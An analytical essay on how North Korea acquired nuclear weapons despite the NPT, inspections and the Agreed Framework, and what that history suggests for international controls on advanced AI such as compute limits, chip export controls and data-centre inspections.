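# North Korea's Nuclear Breakout and the Case for Controlling Advanced AI

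## How North Korea got the bomb, and what the case is used to prove

North Korea is the only country to have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), announced its departure and then built nuclear weapons. It joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested its first device in 2006. People debating how to control advanced artificial intelligence often cite the case, but draw opposite lessons from it. Some take it as proof that no agreement can stop a determined government. Others conclude from the two decades between joining and testing that even a badly flawed system of controls can delay a dangerous technology for a long time.

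### The bargain and the materials

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, allows the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their arsenals. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty offers those members cooperation on civilian nuclear technology and commits the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the non-nuclear members' compliance through safeguards, which are declarations, measurements and inspections meant to show that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

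The treaty was weak on its own. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker in nuclear security, wrote in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that the early treaty resembled a picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. Governments strengthened it after India's 1974 nuclear test. Exporters agreed on which equipment required safeguards, the superpowers pressured their allies, and the threat of sanctions or air strikes backed the rules. Writers use the term nonproliferation "regime" for the treaty and these other measures together.

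The non-proliferation regime concentrates on fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon needs. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. Engineers must then dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Highly enriched uranium is made from natural uranium, less than one per cent of which is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share, typically to around 90 per cent for a weapon. Both routes need large, specialised plants, which inspectors can monitor.

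These plants also have civilian uses, and the NPT lets members own them, so a state can come very close to a weapon without violating the treaty. Specialists call the last step breakout, which means acquiring a forbidden capability after breaking or leaving a commitment not to acquire it. Breakout time is the time between deciding to break out and having the capability, and it is also how long other governments have to notice and respond.

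### From Yongbyon to the present arsenal

The political scientists Nicholas Miller and Vipin Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, trace the programme from its beginnings to 2017. Its main dates are these:

- 1960s to mid-1980s: North Korea asked the Soviet Union and China for help with a weapons programme. Both refused, though Moscow trained its nuclear scientists. At the end of the 1970s Kim Il Sung ordered a reactor at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium from natural uranium, and it was complete by the mid-1980s.
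- 1985: North Korea joined the NPT. Moscow had persuaded it to, at Washington's urging, with an offer of power reactors.
- 1992: After years of delay North Korea admitted IAEA inspectors, who found signs that it had made more plutonium than it declared.
- March 1993: The government gave notice that it would leave the treaty in 90 days, then suspended the notice that summer during talks with the United States.
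- October 1994: Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations with Washington.
- October 2002: The United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the deal soon collapsed.
- January 2003: North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, a step whose legal validity is still in dispute.
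- October 2006: It tested its first device. The yield was under one kiloton (the force of a thousand tonnes of TNT), low enough to suggest that the device had not worked as intended.
- September 2017: Its sixth test yielded well over 100 kilotons, several times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A yield of that size points to a thermonuclear weapon or a fission bomb boosted with fusion fuel.

Nobody outside North Korea can say with confidence how many warheads it has. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated about 60 in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier, according to the Seoul newspaper 메트로신문 in *北 핵탄두 1년 새 10개 늘어 60개 추정* (2026). In August President Trump put the number at 57. A day later the South Korean defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, as The Korea Times reported in *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120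 nuclear weapons* (2026). Ahn then backed away from that figure, explaining that it came from a private research institute, according to Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). In 2017 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had already put the possible total as high as 60, so comparing estimates from different bodies is a poor way to measure how fast the arsenal has grown.

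North Korea is still producing nuclear material. On 25 November 2026 Kim Jong Un toured production sites and the country's nuclear weapons institute to review the year's output, according to Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader inspects nuclear materials production sites* (2026), which relays North Korean state media. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Kim Jong-un Unveils New Nuclear Materials Plant* (2026), described one of the plants as newly built, but Xinhua's account does not include that detail.

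### Proof that nothing works, or proof that delay works

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known realist theorist of international relations, argued that no country had ever stopped another that was determined to get the bomb. Miller and Narang cite the 2003 edition of his work. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test three years later, which makes his claim look like a correct prediction.

Miller and Narang reply that the claim cannot be proved wrong, because Waltz offers no way to measure a state's determination apart from whether it builds the bomb. Any state that gives up can be said not to have wanted the bomb very much. They also list South Korea, Taiwan, West Germany, Iraq and Iran as countries that faced serious threats and pursued the bomb without getting it.

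A defender of Waltz could try to rescue his claim by measuring determination in advance, for instance by what a government has already endured for its programme. Iraq would score high on this measure because it ran a covert weapons programme even after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. UN inspection teams destroyed that programme after the Gulf War of 1991. *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026), an analysis from 38 North, a website about North Korea, argues that Israel's readiness to use force stopped Iraq, Syria and Iran, though it leaves open whether Iran has been stopped for good or only delayed. So Waltz's claim is either empty or, if determination is measured in advance, probably false.

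A narrower version of the claim holds up. Miller and Narang themselves conclude that even a poor state can get the bomb if it wants it badly enough and has enough breathing room, particularly when an ally shields it from pressure. On this view, circumstances matter as much as will. North Korea had China to protect it, while Iraq had no comparable ally.

The claim also rests on an outlier. Statistical studies had found that richer countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and North Korea was among the poorest in the world. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in 2012 that dictatorships built on personal loyalty mismanage complex projects, and he expected the North Korean programme to progress very slowly. Five years later it produced a thermonuclear-scale explosion. The rarity of such cases offers some comfort, but specialists failed to recognise that North Korea was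 one, so anyone designing a control regime for AI would have to plan for a violator that experts had written off.

The opposite reading is that controls were useful because they slowed North Korea down. Almost 21 years passed between its accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test, even though few governments have wanted the bomb more.

North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006, 21 years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would be generous to credit the treaty with all of that delay. For roughly the first seven years, there were no inspectors in the country, and construction at Yongbyon went ahead. The last three years, from 2003 to 2006, came after North Korea had left the treaty. The clearest delay was from 1994 to 2002, when the plutonium plants were frozen under a separate deal with the United States. The treaty contributed to that deal by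 giving the IAEA the right to inspect and other governments a broken promise to object to. Peh and Park similarly argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that people who cite North Korea's breakout as proof of the treaty's failure overlook its role in detection.

The wider record is more favourable to controls. Of about 30 states that have begun nuclear weapons programmes, Miller and Narang count ten that succeeded. Nine have weapons today, because South Africa dismantled its own. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Six of the ten successes came before the treaty opened for signature. Of the four since then, India, Pakistan and South Africa built their weapons outside it, and North Korea is the only state to have built the bomb after joining.

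Sceptics can fairly discount that last figure, because states that meant to build weapons had good reason to stay out of the treaty, and its members were mostly countries that found the promise easy to keep. Robichaud partly agrees, since in his account most governments weighed the pros and cons and decided against the bomb. But he also argues that the non-proliferation regime changed that calculation, because alliances offered security without a bomb while export controls and the threat of sanctions made building one slower and riskier. On this view, the twenty or so abandoned programmes are evidence that pressure and inducements can change a government's decision. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can stop a government that remains set on building a bomb.

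### Why zero is different from few

By the standard of 1963, a world with nine nuclear states is a success. Whether a world with nine builders of advanced AI would be one depends on what the controls are meant to prevent. Many people who want an international agreement fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, and believe nobody yet knows how to control such a system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that holds this view, published a model treaty against superintelligence in November 2025. People with this fear would not accept even one builder, because a single uncontrolled system could be enough to cause the catastrophe.

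That standard is much harder to meet. Suppose ten actors try independently and a regime has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, far better than the two in three that the count of nuclear programmes implies. The chance that all ten fail is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the regime would need about a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. Real attempts are not independent, since one punished cheat may deter the next and one successful cheat may encourage others, but stopping every attempt is still harder than stopping any single one.

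A limit of zero also makes cheating more rewarding. If two rivals have agreed to hold 1,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 800 more, it gains little, because the other can still retaliate with its own 1,000. If they have agreed to hold none, the same 800 warheads give the cheater a monopoly, and it can dictate terms. This helps explain why the United States and Russia have negotiated ceilings on their arsenals but never abolition.

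The NPT bans nuclear weapons for only some of its members, so a country that breaks out does not become the only nuclear power. When North Korea built its bomb, other countries already had thousands of warheads. The bomb protected it against invasion but gave it very little power to coerce anyone else. If no other country had possessed nuclear weapons, the same few devices might have let North Korea take over South Korea by threatening to use them. A ban on superintelligence would lack this safeguard, at least if every government kept to it, because the first violator would face no rival with a comparable system.

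The argument assumes that the violator could control what it built, which supporters of a ban reject. If a superintelligence would destroy everyone, including its makers, cheating would win nothing, but that deters only governments that believe it. A leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that their own engineers can manage it, will focus on the monopoly and discount the risk. Under a rule of zero, much depends on whether the governments most able to cheat share the fear that produced the rule.

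A breakout after 21 years is a failure for anyone who wants a permanent prohibition, but the delay may still be worthwhile. Those years could be very valuable if researchers used them to learn how to make advanced AI systems safe.

### Doubts about the analogy

Several specialists doubt that nuclear history is the right comparison for AI, though it is a popular one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that explicitly use it, and Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds that it has become more popular than about fifty other analogies for AI, including electricity and the Industrial Revolution.

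Christopher LaRoche, a fellow in nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Ankit Panda argued against the nuclear analogy for AI in a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Carnegie's *Proliferation News September 22, 2026* excerpts. In their account, the people who designed the nuclear order began with the bomb as it was and worked towards institutions that might contain it. LaRoche and Panda argue that AI's leading figures instead begin with the finished institutions and look for a way to fit the technology to them, which hides both how fragile the nuclear institutions are and what is peculiar to AI.

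In a passage that Gibbons quotes, they name public release as one peculiarity of AI. Nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to giving a general, improvable and potentially transformative capability to anyone who wants it. The closest parallel in North Korea's case is the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which supplied the country with enrichment technology but had only a handful of customers. A company that publishes open weights, the trained parameters of an AI model, makes them available to anyone with an internet connection and cannot take them back. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues on similar grounds that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too unlike nuclear technology for policy to rest on the comparison.

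These objections apply most strongly to proposals to copy an institution, such as the 2023 suggestion by OpenAI's founders that superintelligence would eventually need something like an IAEA. Robichaud, who is friendlier to the analogy, concedes that IAEA inspectors know what a safe civilian reactor looks like and which activities lead towards a bomb, while there is no agreement on which AI activities are unsafe. The objections are weaker against using North Korea as evidence about how governments behave, because stalling inspectors, trading concessions for aid and sheltering behind a powerful neighbour do not depend on the physics of plutonium.

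LaRoche and Panda also argue, in their podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than pursuing international frameworks, and should come first. North Korea's reactors belonged to a government that outsiders could only bribe, threaten or attack. But private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and the governments of the countries where they operate can already regulate them without a foreign power's consent.

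## Withholding the materials and detecting the cheating

Outside governments had two ways to keep North Korea from a bomb without its cooperation. They could refuse to sell it what a weapons programme needs and watch for signs that it was building a bomb anyway. Refusing sales had almost no effect on the plutonium programme, because North Korea had chosen a production route that needed very little from abroad.

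### A reactor that needed no foreign supplier

Most power reactors burn enriched uranium, which North Korea could not make in the 1970s. Some burn natural uranium but need heavy water, a rare form of water that North Korea could not make either. In *Lessons Learned from the North Korean Nuclear Crises* (2010), the former Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker points out that no supplier was likely to help North Korea get a heavy-water reactor after India used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water to produce the plutonium for its 1974 test. Kim Il Sung's engineers settled on a reactor that uses graphite and gas instead of heavy water and runs on natural uranium, which the country mined itself.

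North Korea copied public designs for both its reactor and its reprocessing plant. Britain had published extensive data on Calder Hall, a reactor that opened in 1956 to make both electricity and plutonium for British weapons. The reprocessing plant was modeled on Eurochemic, a Belgian facility owned by many countries, which had published a great deal about how they built and ran it. Hecker, Lee and Braun (2010) add in *North Korea's Choice* that the reactor also gave North Korea an excuse for reprocessing, because its spent fuel corrodes in storage and even an operator with purely civilian aims would have a reason to dissolve it.

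North Korea did have earlier help from the Soviet Union, which trained its scientists and built it a research reactor in the 1960s. But many countries had similar help. Miller and Narang note that North Korea signed fewer nuclear cooperation agreements than Ireland, Portugal or Indonesia, none of which built a bomb. To stop the Yongbyon reactor, export controls would have had to block ordinary scientific training across much of the world and withdraw already published engineering reports.

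Uranium enrichment, by contrast, did require North Korea to import. Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 to secretly supplying North Korea, Libya and Iran, as Yourish and D'Souza reported in *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later said Khan had sent North Korea "probably a dozen" centrifuges, according to AFP (2005). That was too few to produce a useful amount of bomb-grade uranium, but American officials thought it was enough for North Korea to copy. Hecker cites evidence that North Korea bought aluminium tubes suitable for centrifuges from Russia and tried to buy more from Germany.

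The controls probably delayed North Korea's enrichment program. American agencies had seen reports of enrichment-related purchases as early as the mid-1980s, but North Korea didn't reveal a working centrifuge plant until 2010. The controls don't explain all of that gap, because the government seems to have shelved enrichment in the early 1990s once its plutonium plants worked. The first bomb used plutonium, so it didn't depend on Khan's help.

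Hecker concludes that supply restrictions slow determined states but don't stop them. His own forecasts show how hard it is to tell how much the restrictions have slowed a state. In July 2010, he and his colleagues judged that North Korea could not enrich uranium beyond laboratory scale. That November, North Korean officials walked him through the centrifuge plant.

### What the inspectors found in 1992

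American satellites spotted the Yongbyon reactor early. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (2019), by the retired CIA analyst Torrey Froscher, the CIA had concluded by April 1984 that the reactor would be able to make significant quantities of weapons-grade plutonium. Its purpose was harder to determine. When North Korea joined the NPT the next year, CIA analysts took this as a sign of peaceful intent. In 1986 they thought it unlikely that a government would put a military reactor at a known research centre and then agree to open it to inspectors.

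North Korea therefore gained some trust by joining the treaty, before it had submitted to any checks. It had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement. The IAEA then discovered that it had sent North Korea the wrong documents, and allowed another 18 months. North Korea still had not signed an agreement when that deadline passed in December 1988. The agreement came into force on 10 April 1992.

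On 4 May North Korea handed over its initial report on its nuclear material and plants. The report listed the working reactor, two larger ones under construction, and a reprocessing plant that North Korea called a radiochemical laboratory. North Korea also volunteered that the plant had run once, in 1990, and had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. A bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki takes about 6 kilograms.

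IAEA teams made six inspections between May 1992 and February 1993. They took samples from the plant's waste and from its glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium. One plutonium isotope decays steadily into the element americium. Reprocessing strips the americium out, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. According to Peh and Park, the samples pointed to three reprocessing campaigns between 1989 and 1991, while North Korea had admitted to one. American and other foreign laboratories helped with the analysis, and Hecker thinks its sophistication surprised North Korea.

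The samples showed that the declaration was false but could not establish how much plutonium was missing. IAEA officials estimated 7 to 14 kilograms, according to Peh and Park. Hecker cites a range from less than 2 kilograms to 10. The lowest amount in Hecker's range would have been too little for a single bomb, while the highest IAEA estimate would have been enough for two.

The reprocessing waste could have narrowed the range, because it holds residues from every campaign. In the autumn of 1992 the United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the plant, of a type normally used to store such waste. North Korea had disguised them with newly planted trees and other camouflage, according to a United Nations history of the dispute. The IAEA asked to visit, but North Korea refused, saying the buildings were military installations.

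In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a "special inspection", a power the agency had never used in this way. Safeguards agreements allow such inspections at undeclared sites when routine visits cannot resolve a doubt. The IAEA's board backed him on 25 February, but North Korea refused again, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

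No inspector got into the waste sites in time to settle the matter. The fuel rods also carried a record of how the reactor had run, but in May 1994 North Korea began unloading them without the IAEA present. In June Blix announced that the agency had permanently lost the ability to establish whether North Korea had diverted material to weapons.

### The programme they missed

Intelligence agencies discovered the enrichment programme by following purchases. After 1994, IAEA inspectors were in North Korea to confirm that the plutonium plants stayed shut, and apart from one unfinished reactor elsewhere, they had no authority to look outside Yongbyon. Peh and Park concede that this narrower mandate kept the inspectors from finding the centrifuge work. Robert Einhorn, the American official then in charge of nonproliferation, remembered the agencies' early evidence as "very, very spotty", but by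 2002 it was strong enough for Washington to confront North Korea.

Intelligence without inspectors also produced a costly mistake. In 1998 the US Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri was a secret copy of the Yongbyon plants. In May 1999 North Korea let an American team visit the site in return for 400,000 tons of food aid, and the team found it unsuitable for a reactor or a reprocessing plant. Froscher thinks the agency reached its conclusion partly because it was convinced that North Korea must be cheating somewhere.

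In 1992 satellite images and inspections worked better together than either did alone. Inspectors could date plutonium, which satellites could not do, but they needed the images to find a camouflaged building and know where to look next.

### Exposure and timing

Peh and Park argue that the nonproliferation regime did its job. Neither the NPT nor the IAEA can punish states, so in their view it makes little sense to judge either by whether a determined government got the bomb. But the two can produce evidence that other states will believe. In May 1993 the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, and it based its resolution on the IAEA board's finding. China and others could more easily have dismissed an accusation based only on American satellite photographs.

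Miller and Narang think the exposure came too late to do much good. Strong international pressure began only in the early 1990s, when North Korea already had the material for a weapon or was close to having it. In November 1993, American intelligence reportedly estimated a better-than-even chance that North Korea had already made one or two bombs, although the State Department's analysts dissented.

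Miller and Narang's view fits the dates better. The reprocessing that the inspectors uncovered had ended the year before they arrived, so nobody had been there to stop it. Peh and Park are right that the finding helped to bring about the 1994 freeze, which stopped a reactor that could make about a bomb's worth of plutonium a year. But their standard is generous, because under it a regime succeeds whenever it exposes a violator, even if the exposure changes nothing. They themselves say that detection depends on a body that can act on it.

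Washington knew in 1984 what the reactor could do, and inspectors caught the false declaration within months of arriving. Most of the delay came in between, when North Korea put off inspection despite being a member of the treaty and other governments let it, so detection technology was not the main cause. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites in the states that accept it. The equivalent precaution for an AI agreement would be to have monitoring in place on the day the obligations start, so that no signatory is trusted merely because it has signed.

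### Why AI chips are easier to withhold

Leading AI models need large amounts of computing power, or compute, and most of it comes from specialised chips. A few companies design these chips, with Nvidia far ahead of the rest, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. The most demanding manufacturing step is printing the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

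A government in North Korea's position could not get round controls on AI chips the way North Korea got round the nuclear suppliers. The Calder Hall reactor was 1950s engineering, and a poor country with trained staff could reproduce it from published descriptions about thirty years later. The full design of a current Nvidia chip would be of little use to anyone without a factory able to make it. A copy of a 1950s reactor also produces plutonium that works as well as a new reactor's, whereas AI chips a few generations old need far more time and electricity than current ones to do the same work.

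The fullest proposal to build on this bottleneck is the MIRI draft agreement, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations in total, require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and allow smaller runs without either. Member governments would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

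Some arithmetic shows how these limits fit together. An H100 running at half its peak speed in a low-precision number format performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Sixteen of them would reach $10^{22}$ in

$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds},$$

or about a week. They would need two years to reach $10^{24}$. A hidden store of 1,000 chips, which would cost about $31 million at the same price, would get there in under 12 days. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would keep those 1,000 chips busy for more than three years. So the 16-chip rule makes it slow to cross the legal limit in secret, but a modest hidden store would be enough to do it quickly. The controls have a better chance of stopping runs far above the limit, since those need either many more chips or years of undetected work.

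Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about $5 \times 10^{24}$. A cheat who slightly exceeded the limit would at first have a model weaker than ones already in wide use.

### Ways around the chip controls

Both of those models have open weights. A limit on new training doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can modify it for much less than the original training cost. The Calder Hall reports are a fair comparison up to a point, but North Korea still had to spend years building a reactor from them, while a downloaded model is already a finished product.

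The compute needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling as researchers improve algorithms and data. If it halved every year, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would fit under the $10^{24}$ limit in less than seven years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, checking compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This restriction goes well beyond the NPT, which leaves nuclear research open to all its members. It is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because a few people can carry an improved algorithm in their heads.

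Chips can also be smuggled, since they are small and valuable. Two ordinary servers hold 16 H100s. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024. Even 10,000 chips, if they were as fast as H100s, could together perform $10^{24}$ operations in little more than a day. Under the MIRI draft, China would help enforce the agreement, which would remove the largest market for smuggled chips but not the others.

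A developer can also rent chips that it is barred from importing, as Chinese companies had been doing with Nvidia hardware in overseas data centres. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule affects Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory behind the Kimi models. Unnamed sources quoted in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips overseas.

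That is a forecast from anonymous sources about a rule a few weeks old, and a company has reasons to exaggerate the harm. But it suggests that chips still constrain even a capable laboratory with a large domestic industry behind it. The predicted effect is a delay, much like the one nuclear export controls seem to have imposed on North Korean enrichment. Moonshot has also published the weights of several of its models, so delaying its work would slow everyone who relies on them.

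Much less is public about North Korea's own AI. Hyuk Kim, in a January 2024 study for 38 North, found that North Korean researchers had published on machine learning for uses including war games and reactor safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies, earning money for the government. They did not need to import advanced chips to do this. There is no clear public sign that North Korea can train a model near the frontier. Chip controls may well keep it that way, but they do little to stop North Korea from using models that others have trained.

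### Inspecting a data centre

A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, but it is difficult to find out what its chips are doing. Inspectors can check a reactor's few possible uses by counting fuel rods and sealing doors, whereas the same chips can run a public chatbot and train a forbidden model on the same day. Scher and colleagues would first have inspectors distinguish between running existing models and training new ones. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually handle much of this monitoring, but those mechanisms still need development, so inspectors would start with continuous physical access.

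Few governments would welcome that. The memory of an AI data centre may hold a company's most valuable trade secrets, customers' private data and, increasingly, military or intelligence work. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. North Korea called its waste sites military installations to keep inspectors out, and American satellite images cast doubt on that claim. A government that said the same of a data centre might well be telling the truth, and satellite images of the building would not show whether it was.

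The IAEA addresses this problem by letting states shield sensitive equipment during visits, an arrangement called managed access, and by keeping what it learns confidential. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed something similar for AI. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would later have to prove to an inspector that its declared training run had produced that snapshot. The scheme depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are, so a hidden store of chips would defeat it, just as a hidden plant defeats nuclear accounting.

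Detecting cheating also depends on keeping records during training. In 1992 the inspectors could catch North Korea in a lie about events up to three years old because the plutonium in the glove boxes had been decaying at a known rate. A training run leaves no such residue, only logs and files that the operator controls and can erase in minutes, so an inspector who arrived at a data centre three years later might find nothing to test.

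## The freeze, the talks and the right to leave

By June 1994 the IAEA could no longer reconstruct what North Korea had done with its plutonium, and the Clinton administration was planning for an air strike on Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that month and came back with an offer from Kim Il Sung to freeze the programme in return for talks. Kim died a few weeks later. His son, Kim Jong Il, finished the negotiations, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

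### What each side promised

North Korea agreed to shut its working reactor and its reprocessing plant, to stop building two much larger reactors, and to stay in the NPT. IAEA inspectors remained in the country to watch the frozen plants. North Korea also promised not to reprocess the 8,000 fuel rods it had unloaded that spring. By Hecker's account, the rods held 20 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. That is enough for three to five bombs at 6 kilograms each. The United States paid to have the rods sealed in containers, which took from 1996 to 2000.

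In return, the United States agreed to arrange two light-water reactors of 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime. A new consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would build the reactors, mostly with South Korean and Japanese money. North Korea would have had to import the enriched fuel to run them. The United States would also give formal assurances against nuclear attack, and both governments promised to move towards normal relations.

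The negotiators tied the hardest steps to progress on the new reactors. North Korea did not have to open its nuclear past to inspectors until a "significant portion" of the project was complete. The fuel rods would leave the country only once nuclear components began to arrive, and the old reactors would be dismantled before the second new one was finished. This spared North Korea from giving everything up before it received what it had been promised. But every construction delay also postponed the inspections and kept the plutonium in North Korea.

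### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist at Harvard, points out in *The Iran nuclear deal has North Korea written all over it* (The World, 2015) that the freeze held for eight years. North Korea cheated in other ways during that time but produced no plutonium for weapons.

The working reactor could have produced plutonium for roughly eight bombs over those eight years, and the freeze kept the plutonium for another three to five in the fuel rods. The unfinished reactors were expected to produce about 275 kilograms a year, enough for more than 40 weapons (Pollack, 2003, *The United States, North Korea, and the End*). Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that without the deal North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by then, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed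 Framework at a Glance*.

North Korea could have reached 100 bombs only if both large reactors had run at full output for about two years before 2003. A country that went through a catastrophic famine in the mid-1990s might not have managed that, so Hubbard's figure is best read as an upper limit. The lower figure, about a dozen bombs, doesn't depend on the large reactors.

### Why the deal collapsed

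The American side fell behind on its commitments almost at once. Weeks after the signing, Republicans won control of Congress, and many of them opposed the deal. President Clinton had promised Kim Jong Il in a letter to use the "full powers of my office" to get the reactors built, but under its terms any American replacement for the project needed congressional approval. KEDO had to ask governments for money every year, and the oil repeatedly arrived late.

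The *Agreed Framework*, reproduced on the website Atomic Archive, called on both sides to reduce barriers to trade within three months. Washington's main easing of sanctions came in June 2000, more than five years after the deadline. KEDO poured the first reactor's concrete in August 2002, and that November the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that completion was unlikely until well after 2010.

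North Korea started a secret enrichment programme in the late 1990s with help from the Khan network. Whether this broke the deal depends on how one reads it. The freeze covered only plutonium plants, but North Korea had also promised to "consistently take steps" to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea, in which both countries renounced enrichment. American officials said that North Korea had violated the letter and the spirit of the deal, while Miller and Narang, in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, say only that it had clearly violated at least the spirit. The officials' reading is more convincing, because buying centrifuges was not a step towards carrying out a ban on enrichment.

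Hecker's explanation is that the two governments understood the deal differently. Washington saw it as a nonproliferation agreement and could consider it successful as long as the plants stayed shut. North Korea cared most about the promise of normal political and economic relations, and by that measure it had given up its reactors for very little. On this account, the enrichment programme looks like a hedge in case the United States broke its promises, though it could equally have been a plan to get the bomb whatever Washington did. The timing fits both explanations, but North Korea repeatedly blocked American proposals for a diplomatic office in Pyongyang, which weakens the first.

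In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly confronted North Korean officials with the intelligence on enrichment. The Americans said the officials admitted to the programme, but North Korea then denied it. John Bolton, the State Department's arms control chief, later wrote that the intelligence "was the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework." KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea announced in December that it would restart its frozen plants, and expelled the inspectors at the end of the month.

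The Clinton administration had handled early signs of enrichment differently. It chose to negotiate further agreements on top of the existing one, because the plutonium programme was much the larger threat. In November 2002 the CIA thought the centrifuge plant was at least three years from operating, while the fuel rods containing the plutonium were already at Yongbyon. By the end of 2004 the IAEA's director judged that North Korea probably had enough plutonium for four to six bombs, about as much as the rods had contained. Bolton's defenders can say that paying a known cheat invites more cheating. Washington could have responded to that risk by holding back further benefits while still supplying the oil that kept the plutonium plants shut.

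An AI agreement could reward its members sooner. Under the MIRI draft agreement, a state may keep using its AI chips as long as inspectors can verify what the chips are doing. That benefit starts on the first day and doesn't depend on a foreign legislature voting to fund it.

### The Six-Party Talks

China hosted new negotiations with the United States, both Koreas, Japan and Russia from August 2003. In September 2005 the six governments signed a joint statement. North Korea committed to complete and verifiable denuclearisation, and the others offered security assurances, economic aid, and light-water reactors once it had returned to the NPT.

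The statement stalled over $24 million in North Korean funds. American financial sanctions against the country's illicit business had left the money frozen in a Macao bank, Banco Delta Asia, and banks elsewhere stopped dealing with North Korea. It stayed away from the talks in protest and tested its first bomb in October 2006. In February 2007 the six governments agreed on a new freeze at Yongbyon, with inspections, in return for fuel, aid and the lifting of some sanctions.

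North Korea wanted its $24 million returned through an American bank, to show other banks that they could safely do business with it. No commercial bank would handle the transfer, so the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed the money on. DeTrani, a former American envoy to the talks, writes in *Lessons Learned After 25 Years of Failed Negotiations* that North Korea may have taken this as proof that Washington badly wanted a deal. He also thinks the United States should never have walked away in 2002, because negotiations are easy to leave and hard to restart.

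The 2007 deal broke down over verification. In 2008 the United States was slow to take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and North Korea blocked the inspectors at Yongbyon. That October the two sides agreed on verification measures in exchange for North Korea's removal from the list. North Korea then refused to sign a written protocol that would have let monitors visit suspect sites, and the United States suspended fuel deliveries. In April 2009 North Korea tested a long-range missile, which brought tighter sanctions. It then expelled the inspectors and quit the talks, and in May it tested a second bomb.

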